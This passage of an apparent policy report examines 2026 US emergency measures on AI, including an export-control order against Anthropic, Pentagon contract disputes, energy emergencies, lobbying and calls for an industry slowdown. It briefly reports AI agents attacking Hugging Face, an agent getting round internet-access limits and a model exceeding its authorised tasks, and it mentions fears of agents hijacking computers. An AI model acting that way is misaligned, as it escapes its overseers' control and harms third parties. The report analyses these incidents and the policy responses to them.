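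Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers and is an Anthropic customer, sued over the order in Washington on June 23. The order had cut off its developers in Canada, and Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. It asked the judge to set the order aside, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026)). Anthropic did not join the suit and publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter.

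Legion dropped its claims within days after the order was lifted (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The case ended without a ruling on whether using a model is an export, and the question was still open in December 2026. Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, had said he sued because of the precedent. He feared that the government could treat OpenAI or any other developer the same way (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*).

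### What ordinary procedure would have supplied

Congress exempted most export control from the statute that governs ordinary rulemaking and lawsuits against agencies, and the exemption applies even in calm times. The table therefore compares the order with what a company could normally expect from a regulator, rather than with what the law required of the Commerce Department.

| Normal safeguard | In the June 2026 order |
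|---|---|
| Notice before a rule takes effect | A phone call with a 90-minute deadline, by Anthropic's account, and none for its customers |
| Published reasons and evidence | A confidential letter that named a risk but gave no supporting facts |
| Review by other departments | None, according to Kessler |
| A hearing | None before the order took effect |
| Criteria for lifting the restriction | Not stated in advance, and settled in private talks |
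| Criteria and a procedure for reimposing it | None beyond a breach of the commitments or changed circumstances |
| The same rule for every developer | An order against one company |

Some of these omissions are easier to defend than others. An agency that believes attackers are about to exploit a weakness cannot publish a draft and wait for comments, and it may have to keep the technical details secret. But urgency and secrecy do not explain why the agency could not give Anthropic the evidence in confidence, or why it published no criteria after the danger had passed.

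Commerce showed in November that it can publish a rule and bring it into force quickly. Its new rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on November 19, three days after its release, and the public has until January 19, 2027 to comment (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Companies can read the rule's thresholds and exceptions. Such a rule takes far longer to prepare than a letter, so it could not have replaced the June order on the first night, but Commerce could have started work on a rule for models while Fable was still offline. The chip rule also lets BIS impose further licence requirements by informing a company individually.

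### Speed, discretion and reversal

The order supports the claim that the executive can act on an AI threat much faster than a legislature. Amazon called on Thursday evening, and the model was off by Friday night. The order worked because Fable ran on servers Anthropic controlled and the company obeyed. A letter would have done little to stop people from using a model whose weights anyone could download.

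The need for speed was a better justification for issuing the order than for keeping it in force for the next two and a half weeks. Under Ackerman's timetable, the order would have lapsed on June 19 unless Congress voted to extend it. Frazier's 14-day limit, designed for state governors, would have expired on June 26. Without delaying the shutdown, either limit would have forced officials to show legislators their evidence while the restrictions were still in force. The House committee first questioned Kessler two weeks after the order had ended.

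The risk of arbitrary use is harder to assess, because it partly depends on motive. Officials told Axios that they restricted only Anthropic because no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and that any future model at that level would also have to go through the administration. This would be a fair principle if the government published the level and tested every developer's models against it. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. A federal judge in California called that earlier expulsion "unlawful retaliation" in August (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A divided appeals panel in Washington, however, let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's models, a decision the company wants reconsidered (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense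 Supply Risk Ban*).

None of this proves that the June order was a punishment. One of Anthropic's own investors raised the alarm, and an administration that only wanted to hurt the company would probably not have let it back so soon. But without published criteria, outsiders could not easily have told an honest decision from a vindictive one. Earlier that month, Amodei had proposed a statute that included protection against this problem.

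The government lifted the order within weeks, and the models returned with only modest changes. This is evidence against the fear that emergency measures always become permanent. But the government still has the power it used, and the order ended before a judge could decide whether it was lawful. Other developers have also taken notice. On the day Lutnick partly released Mythos, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a short list of government-approved partners (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*), and Spencer Fane adds that the government had asked it to. Someone familiar with the June order had told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", which would mean the country acquired one without a vote.

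The order is also weak evidence of how governments would respond to a claim of existential risk. Lutnick wrote about foreign military intelligence and Sacks about a cyberweapon, and neither based the case on human extinction. A measure meant to prevent extinction would have had to restrict Americans as well as foreigners, and to cover the training of more capable models, which Anthropic remained free to continue throughout the 18 days.

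## Emergency powers used to compel or speed up AI development

The export-control order kept a model away from its users, but US officials have also cited national security to obtain AI systems on the government's terms and to get data centres and power plants running sooner. The most powerful law available for obtaining AI systems is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, a Korean War statute that Biden used in 2023 to impose a reporting duty on AI developers.

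### What the Defense Production Act allows

At first the act also let the government requisition property, cap wages and prices, settle labour disputes and control consumer loans. Congress let those powers expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Three of the original seven titles, or parts, remain, and Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes them:

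- Title I covers priority orders. The president can make a company accept a government contract and fill it before its other orders, whenever he thinks this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense".
- Title III covers financing. The government can offer loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and promises to buy, so that companies produce more of what the country's defence needs.
- Title VII contains definitions and several smaller powers. The government can demand information from companies, and can approve voluntary agreements between competitors.

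Presidents now use the act for much more than war. Trump and Biden both used it against Covid-19, and Biden later used it for munitions and clean energy. In his second term Trump has used it for minerals, natural gas and weapons. In June 2026 he let munitions makers cooperate in ways that might otherwise count as anti-competitive (Defense Daily, *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*). In September he let the Interior and Energy departments use some of the act's energy powers independently (*Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments*, 2026). By October the act's funds were going to energy projects that Republicans favoured, including a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

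*The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to subsidise industries they like. Congress shares the responsibility because it has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the act since fiscal year 2020.

The Defense Production Act has always had a sunset clause, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times. It lapsed for ten months in 1990 and 1991 and again briefly in autumn 2025. A few sections never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and one of them covers voluntary agreements.

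Most of the DPA was due to lapse on September 30, 2026. Congress extended it only until December 11, through a stopgap budget law that passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48 (GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). The law's text in the Congressional Record (2026) extends the DPA in one sentence, among provisions on grain standards and passport fees. A sunset clause can force legislators to vote on a power without ensuring that they debate it.

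A longer renewal has support but has moved slowly. In April a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the act to 2031. Palmer (2026) proposed adding the same extension to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). But in July the Senate failed to open debate on its version of that bill (MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*).

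The committee's bill would also limit Title I to national emergencies, natural disasters and public-health emergencies. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because a president can declare a national emergency without anyone else's approval. But the president would still have to connect the order to that emergency, which current law does not require.

### From reporting to compulsion

Biden based the reporting duty on Title VII, so developers had to disclose information but did not have to build, sell or change anything. Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

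On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) if the company did not accept the Pentagon's contract terms by that Friday. In an essay excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act*, Alan Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably meant Title I of the act, and called this "an enormous escalation" from Biden's use of it. Biden's order makes it harder to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all, but it required companies to answer questions, so it is a poor precedent for forcing one to supply a product.

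Rozenshtein distinguished two demands that Hegseth might make. The first was that Anthropic supply its AI model, Claude, without the contract's limits on military use. The government could call this the same product on different terms, but Anthropic could say that it had never offered the product without those limits. The second was that Anthropic retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refused certain tasks. That would be harder to defend as a priority order, because Anthropic's engineers would have to make something new, whereas a steel mill that fills the army's order first still makes its usual steel.

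No court has decided either question, because Hegseth did not carry out the threat. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without congressional authority, so a case would probably have depended on how much the DPA's wording allows.

### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That July, Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million. It was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks.

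The dispute began in September 2025, according to Anthropic's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The department insisted on using Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal weapons that operate without human control. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days.

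Neither side gave way by the Friday deadline. On February 27, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth issued formal orders in early March naming the company a "supply chain risk". The government more often uses this label for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive it, according to Thubron, in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*.

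Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 and 10 U.S.C. § 3252. He found under the first that excluding Anthropic was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. He also declared an urgent national security interest, which let him act before giving the company the usual notice and chance to respond. The department then had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and contractors could no longer use them in their work for the department.

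The 180-day removal period makes the claim of urgency less convincing. Replacing software in classified systems takes time, and the department may have wanted to stop new uses at once. But it could probably have heard Anthropic's objections in the first few weeks without delaying the removal much.

### Who should set the terms of military use

The Pentagon's best argument is that the elected president and Congress should set military policy, and an AI company that forbids lawful uses is setting part of that policy even though nobody elected its managers. If Anthropic may rule out some missions because of its values, another supplier with different values could rule out others, and commanders would have to plan around both sets of limits.

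The department also needs to know what its tools will do. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later ruled for the Pentagon, wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to block work that the department considered authorised and necessary (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The central point, according to Eastman's *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (2026), is that the Pentagon does not have to depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

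Anthropic replies that it stated its two limits openly and that the Pentagon originally agreed to them. Amodei feared that the military might use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In ordinary commerce, a company can refuse to sell a product for a purpose it objects to, and the customer can buy from another company. Anthropic had not threatened to sabotage Claude or to switch it off during a battle.

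The Pentagon's argument clearly justifies ending the contract and hiring a competitor, which normal procurement rules allow. It gives less support to a label that makes other companies stop using Claude in their defence work. The department replies that checking each use separately would be slow, costly and uncertain, so it preferred to end all such use.

If elected officials should decide, Congress should have a say too. "Any lawful use" protects the public only as well as the law does, and Rozenshtein points out that Congress has not set substantive rules for military AI. He thinks Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had passed laws on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

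Within about a week, Hegseth had treated Claude as both worth commandeering and a danger to the supply chain. These positions are not quite contradictory, since a supplier's control over a tool matters more when the armed forces depend on it. But the supply-chain designation came after Anthropic refused to change the contract, not after anyone found a new fault in Claude, which suggests that Hegseth mainly wanted different terms.

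### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In spring 2026 a federal court in California stopped the administration from enforcing its wider ban on Claude. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion while the case continued. Thubron reports that its judges saw Anthropic's likely losses as mainly financial and gave more weight to military purchasing during an active conflict.

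On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under § 3252. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She held that it did not apply to a company enforcing its contract in good faith. She also found that the department had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech. In her view, officials wanted to make a "public example" of the company for criticising the government, and had no articulable reason to expect sabotage (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

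On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under § 4713, which covers "any person" who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training Claude to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it. The two judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

The rulings differ legally mostly because the two statutes are worded differently, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252. The courts disagree more directly about retaliation. The majority found that the contract dispute caused the exclusion, because the department had kept working with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety. That history is good evidence that officials did not exclude Anthropic merely for holding those views, but weaker evidence about their motives after the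 company had publicly defied them.

The majority also accepted a hearing after the exclusion instead of before it, given the need for speed. Anthropic's petition quotes the judges as excusing procedural gaps because an earlier hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. That reasoning would let an official skip a hearing whenever he had already made up his mind.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" as covering only hostile or deceptive acts, like the sabotage the law lists alongside it, and warned that the majority's reading could reach any contractor that enforces terms the government dislikes. Under that reading, according to National Law Review, a software company that can cut off customers for not paying could in principle be a supply chain risk.

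The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but does not ban Claude from the whole federal government. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. Anthropic's supporters include former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with no decision yet announced, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed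 rulings in favour of the executive.

A think tank aligned with Trump filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, which urged the court to refuse a rehearing and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats frontier models pose to the world (Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). A developer that warns of such threats gives officials a reason to control its product, and they may use that control for purposes it opposes. But the warnings do little to settle whether a company or a defence department should decide how the military uses the product.

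### Energy and data centres

Compelling one developer would do little to help the United States in an AI race if American companies could not get enough electricity. On January 20, 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency under the National Emergencies Act and told agencies to use any emergency powers they had to approve energy projects faster. This mainly affected rules on environmental review, endangered species and construction in wetlands. In April the Interior Department introduced emergency procedures that cut some environmental reviews from about a year to 14 days, and fuller reviews from about two years to 28 days.

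The declaration predicts that demand from "the next generation of technology" will worsen the energy shortage, but it does not mention AI by name. Three days later, Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos that emergency approvals would let AI companies build power plants without waiting for years.

Trump left wind and solar power out of the declaration's definition of energy. This was an odd choice if the country urgently needed electricity for data centres, because solar farms are among the quickest power plants to build. Supporters can answer that data centres need power at night and in calm weather, which is a reason to add gas plants but not to deny solar farms the same fast approval.

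In February 2025 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against a resolution to end the emergency. Fifteen states sued in May, arguing that there was no real emergency and that agencies were unlawfully skipping reviews.

The Energy Department has also kept old power plants open. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets it order a plant to run during an emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand, even if running it breaks an environmental rule. In May 2025 the department used this power on the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, eight days before it was due to close. A similar order kept two units of the Eddystone plant near Philadelphia available. Each order lasts 90 days, and the department has repeatedly renewed them.

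An executive order of April 2025 had directed the department to speed up such orders and cited the growth of AI data centres as one cause of rising electricity demand. Michigan's attorney general challenged the Campbell order in court, arguing that a closure planned for years is not an emergency. The objection is strong because state regulators had already approved the plan. The government can reply that demand has grown faster than planners expected, and that keeping an existing plant open is much quicker than building a new one. That might justify one or two orders while a utility finds other supplies, but with each renewal the orders look more like ordinary energy policy than a response to an emergency.

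The federal government has used more ordinary means for the data centres themselves. In January 2025, Biden issued an order opening federal sites to them. CNAS, a think tank in Washington, called this a beginning and asked the government to speed up energy permits for data centres too. In July 2025, Trump replaced Biden's order with his own, which covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power and the equipment that supplies them. He told agencies to offer federal land, use existing exemptions from environmental review and put large projects on a faster permit track. He relied on his ordinary authority over federal agencies and did not declare a new emergency.

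In *Developing an AI Action Plan*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had proposed a more exceptional route, in which the president would use his emergency powers over military construction to build secure data centres for the Defense Department, and would also use exemptions from environmental laws. Trump used one of those construction powers in 2019 to pay for part of his border wall.

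The energy emergency has the weakest stated link to AI but the broadest legal effect. The data-centre order is explicitly about AI and mostly speeds up existing procedures. Counting only measures that mention AI would miss much of what emergency powers have done for the industry, but counting every gas pipeline as AI policy would exaggerate it, since homes and factories use the energy too.

### Proposals to secure AI companies

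On November 30, 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat frontier developers' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Aschenbrenner had made a similar point in 2024.

There is a good case for some government role, because a company bears only part of the loss if a foreign state steals its model and will probably spend too little on guarding it. The government could pay for better security through contracts developers can refuse, or Congress could require it by statute. If a president instead ordered an unwilling company to admit federal guards or dismiss foreign staff, the order would raise the question Hegseth faced in February, of whether a law written for factories lets the government run part of an AI laboratory.

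### The measures compared

The table lists the main federal measures from 2023 to 2026, including the export-control order. "Restrain" means limiting or supervising AI, "compel" means pressing a developer to supply it on the government's terms, and "speed up" means removing obstacles to building it.

| Measure | Threat claimed | Rule affected | Direction | Ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty for developers, 2023 | Dangerous models | Legislation: no new vote in Congress | Restrain | Yes, in January 2025 |
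| National energy emergency, January 2025 | Energy shortage | Environmental review and permits | Speed up | Senate refused to end it in February 2025 |
| Orders keeping power plants open, from May 2025 | Blackouts | Planned closures and pollution limits | Speed up | Repeatedly renewed |
| Data-centre permits, July 2025 | Loss of the US lead in AI | Length of environmental review | Speed up | No expiry date |
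| Threat to use the DPA, February 2026 | Armed forces without the AI they need | Freedom to refuse a contract | Compel | Not carried out |
| Supply chain designations, March 2026 | Unreliable military supplier | Notice and a hearing before exclusion | Compel, by excluding the company | One set aside in August; the other still in force in late November |
| Export-control order, June 2026 | Use by foreign military intelligence | Public rulemaking | Restrain | Yes, after 18 days |

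## What developers and officials gain and lose

If emergency claims mainly serve the people who make them, one would expect those people to ask for things that benefit them and to give up very little. By December 2026, developers and officials had done enough for outsiders to check whether this was happening.

### What developers asked for

In March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI made several requests, arguing that they would help the United States stay ahead of China. It wanted training on copyrighted works to count as fair use, so that developers would not have to ask authors for permission or pay them. If Chinese developers could train on any data and American ones could not, OpenAI wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". It also wanted the federal government to shield developers from state AI laws if they volunteered to work with the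 government on security.

Both requests would have saved OpenAI money, since newspapers and authors were already suing it over its training data. The argument about China has some merit, because more data usually makes a better model. But it supports only letting developers use the data, not letting them use it for free. Congress could allow the training and still make developers pay, just as it lets musicians record other people's songs for a set fee.

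Anthropic's proposals for the same plan also served its own interests. It asked for tighter limits on chip exports, which would hold back its Chinese competitors, and for 50 gigawatts of new electricity for AI by 2027. It also wanted the government to test models for security risks. Testing would have cost Anthropic something, but less than it would have cost a smaller company.

Requests like these are weak evidence of a company's motives, because it would make them whether it cared only about profit or sincerely believed its own success was good for the country.

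### Lobbying and campaign money

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry influences regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering policymakers towards some problems and away from others. Emergency framing is one way to do this. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. Seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned officials' deference to high-status companies.

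The 17 experts in the study mostly worried that the industry would get no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others, whereas Sacks accuses Anthropic of using fear to get strict rules. The study reports the experts' beliefs about corporate influence and does not measure how much influence companies had.

Campaign spending also suggests that most of the industry's political money opposes strict rules. Leading the Future, a political fund whose main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It calls for a single, light federal standard and warns that a patchwork of state laws would help China. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own funds, mainly to oppose state regulation. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action,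 which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Direct lobbying is cheaper. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while Meta spent about $26 million, which also covered many subjects besides AI.

These sums count against the idea that warnings of extinction are the industry's main way of shaping the law. Capture theory gives at least as much reason to examine the race argument, which had more money behind it and was used to argue for fewer rules. Anthropic's donation is consistent with sincere concern, since it supported laws that would bind the company. It is also consistent with self-interest, because a company that markets itself as careful gains when the law requires its competitors to be careful too.

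### How rivals loosen a company's rules

Competition has weakened some promises in developers' frontier safety policies, including Anthropic's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the version of its policy that took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that even the older policy let Anthropic lower a required safeguard if another developer had passed the same danger level without it.

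In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

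Mengesha explains the weakening as a public-goods problem, in which everyone benefits from one company's caution but that company bears most of the cost. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a three-month pause would prevent $10 billion in expected damage, $500 million of which the developer would have had to pay. If the developer pauses alone, it loses $2 billion as customers leave for its rivals, so it ends up $1.5 billion worse off. If its rivals pause too, customers have no better alternative, so the pause costs the developer only $300 million and it ends up $200 million better off.

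A company in this position can sincerely want to pause and still refuse to do so alone. If several companies let themselves match a careless rival, the least careful one may set the standard for all. Mengesha adds that companies like vague commitments because these leave them more freedom in negotiations with regulators and competitors. The February change therefore fits both explanations. Anthropic may have believed that stopping alone would only leave AI development to less careful companies, and it also got rid of a promise that could have cost it billions.

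Mengesha suggests a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would say in advance how they would respond to particular emergencies. They might also post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act, so outsiders would not have to guess whether a company meant its promise. A promise would be hard to enforce if the company that made it also decided whether the emergency had arrived, so Mengesha would have an independent panel choose the scenarios.

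### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped some work after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's next pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Reuters relayed the news of OpenAI's cancelled model launch in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

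| Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, meant to prepare them for release | Two weeks in August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training exercises | Several weeks, the training exercises included |
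| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, after an agent got round limits on internet access | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks | Shelved |

OpenAI also slowed its development work more broadly, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis.

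These decisions cost money, and a company that used safety only as a slogan would have tried to avoid them. The shelved release is the best evidence of caution, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the model had hurt any customers. The August pauses are weaker evidence. The whole industry knew about the attack by then, and OpenAI had good commercial reasons to stop for two weeks, because another attack could bring lawsuits, frightened customers and strict new laws. Even the shelved release might have a selfish explanation, since OpenAI could hardly have defended itself in court if it had sold a model that had failed the company's own safety tests.

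The pauses also make the written policies look like poor predictors of behaviour. OpenAI had given itself a way to relax its safeguards but stopped work anyway. Anthropic stopped some of its training six months after dropping its pledge to pause. But each pause followed a specific failure, and most were short. They don't show what either company would do if it had to stop for a year while a rival overtook it.

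### The call for a joint slowdown

In July 2026 senior employees of several leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They acknowledged the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Such an effort might have reduced the value of the signatories' shares. In September Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and said that AI's developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. People who give up a job, or ask the government to slow their own employer, are easier to believe than a company whose warning might win it customers.

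Days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, which might outrun people's ability to control it. And the attack on Hugging Face made him worry that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

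1. Every frontier developer would admit outside evaluators and give them nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the problem of checking compliance seriously.

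Unlike the advocates of a halt, Amodei wanted training to continue. He thought even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to study how models go wrong. He also thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

Amodei's case also depended on normal politics being slow. That June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In September he wrote that because "passing laws can take time", companies should also work together voluntarily to set standards (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Here a company was using emergency framing to argue for relaxing competition law.

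Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call the same day. Altman promised to admit evaluators as well. Musk said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new abilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Under his version, companies might keep racing inside their laboratories, where the July attack began.

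Some of Amodei's proposal would require little sacrifice from Anthropic. He wrote that coordinated pacing would provide time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so support for that part is weak evidence of a willingness to give anything up. The proposal's timing is harder to interpret because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. The company might have wanted to look responsible before the sale, but a promise to slow down could also put off investors, who like fast growth.

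Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators is a better test of its sincerity, because evaluators could leak secrets or report embarrassing failures, and no rival had yet agreed to admit them. By November it had begun working with them. But the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that both Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators less than the employee-like access they had promised, because full access proved expensive and exposed their intellectual property. A sincere company might not have discovered those problems until it tried. But a company that promises full access and delivers less also gets most of the good publicity with less expense and exposure.

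In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. It also opposed letting a federal law block stricter state laws in most areas, and opposed giving companies that comply with the federal law protection from lawsuits. These last two positions go against Anthropic's financial interest, and a company seeking protection from competitors and courts would be unlikely to take them. But Anthropic gives up fairly little by holding them while Congress has not passed anything.

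Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts they would bind anyone. He says Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy that actually guides its work. If a developer that asked for regulation does this, one that never wanted it could do so more easily.

### Why a slowdown may break competition law

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide on its own to slow its work. But the law firm Holland & Knight warns that if it agrees with its rivals to slow down, a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output or delay innovation, much like an agreement between carmakers to postpone a better engine.

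A good motive may not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the society could not defend its ban by saying that competition was harmful. Developers who say that racing one another is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

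Competition law is meant to keep rival companies in something like a prisoner's dilemma, where each has to improve its product because the others might, and customers benefit. Advocates of a slowdown want to get developers out of the same dilemma because they think it harms the public. In the invented example above, developers could afford to pause together because customers had nowhere better to go, which is the situation regulators fear.

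An agreed slowdown could also protect the leading companies. Anthropic and OpenAI were well ahead of most competitors in late 2026. If everyone slowed by the same amount, the two companies would keep their lead and could spend less on defending it. The agreed standards might forbid a new method that a smaller developer hoped to use to catch up, or require tests that the developer could not afford. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that the rules should not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

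On September 18, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement when their leaders endorsed Amodei's essay, and that slower progress will make the subscriptions worth less. They accept that each company is free to slow down on its own. Public statements of agreement are weak evidence of a binding deal, and Musk says research would not slow at all. But the plaintiffs also cite the employees' July letter, so people who warn of a danger and call for a joint response now risk having their words used in court.

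### What regulators have said

In his essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), responded sceptically three days later. He said he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", he said, as quoted in The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

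Other enforcers also doubted that companies needed an antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the division under Biden, said that the law does not prohibit real cooperation on safety and security. A 2014 policy statement supports their view. In it, the FTC and the Justice Department told companies that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

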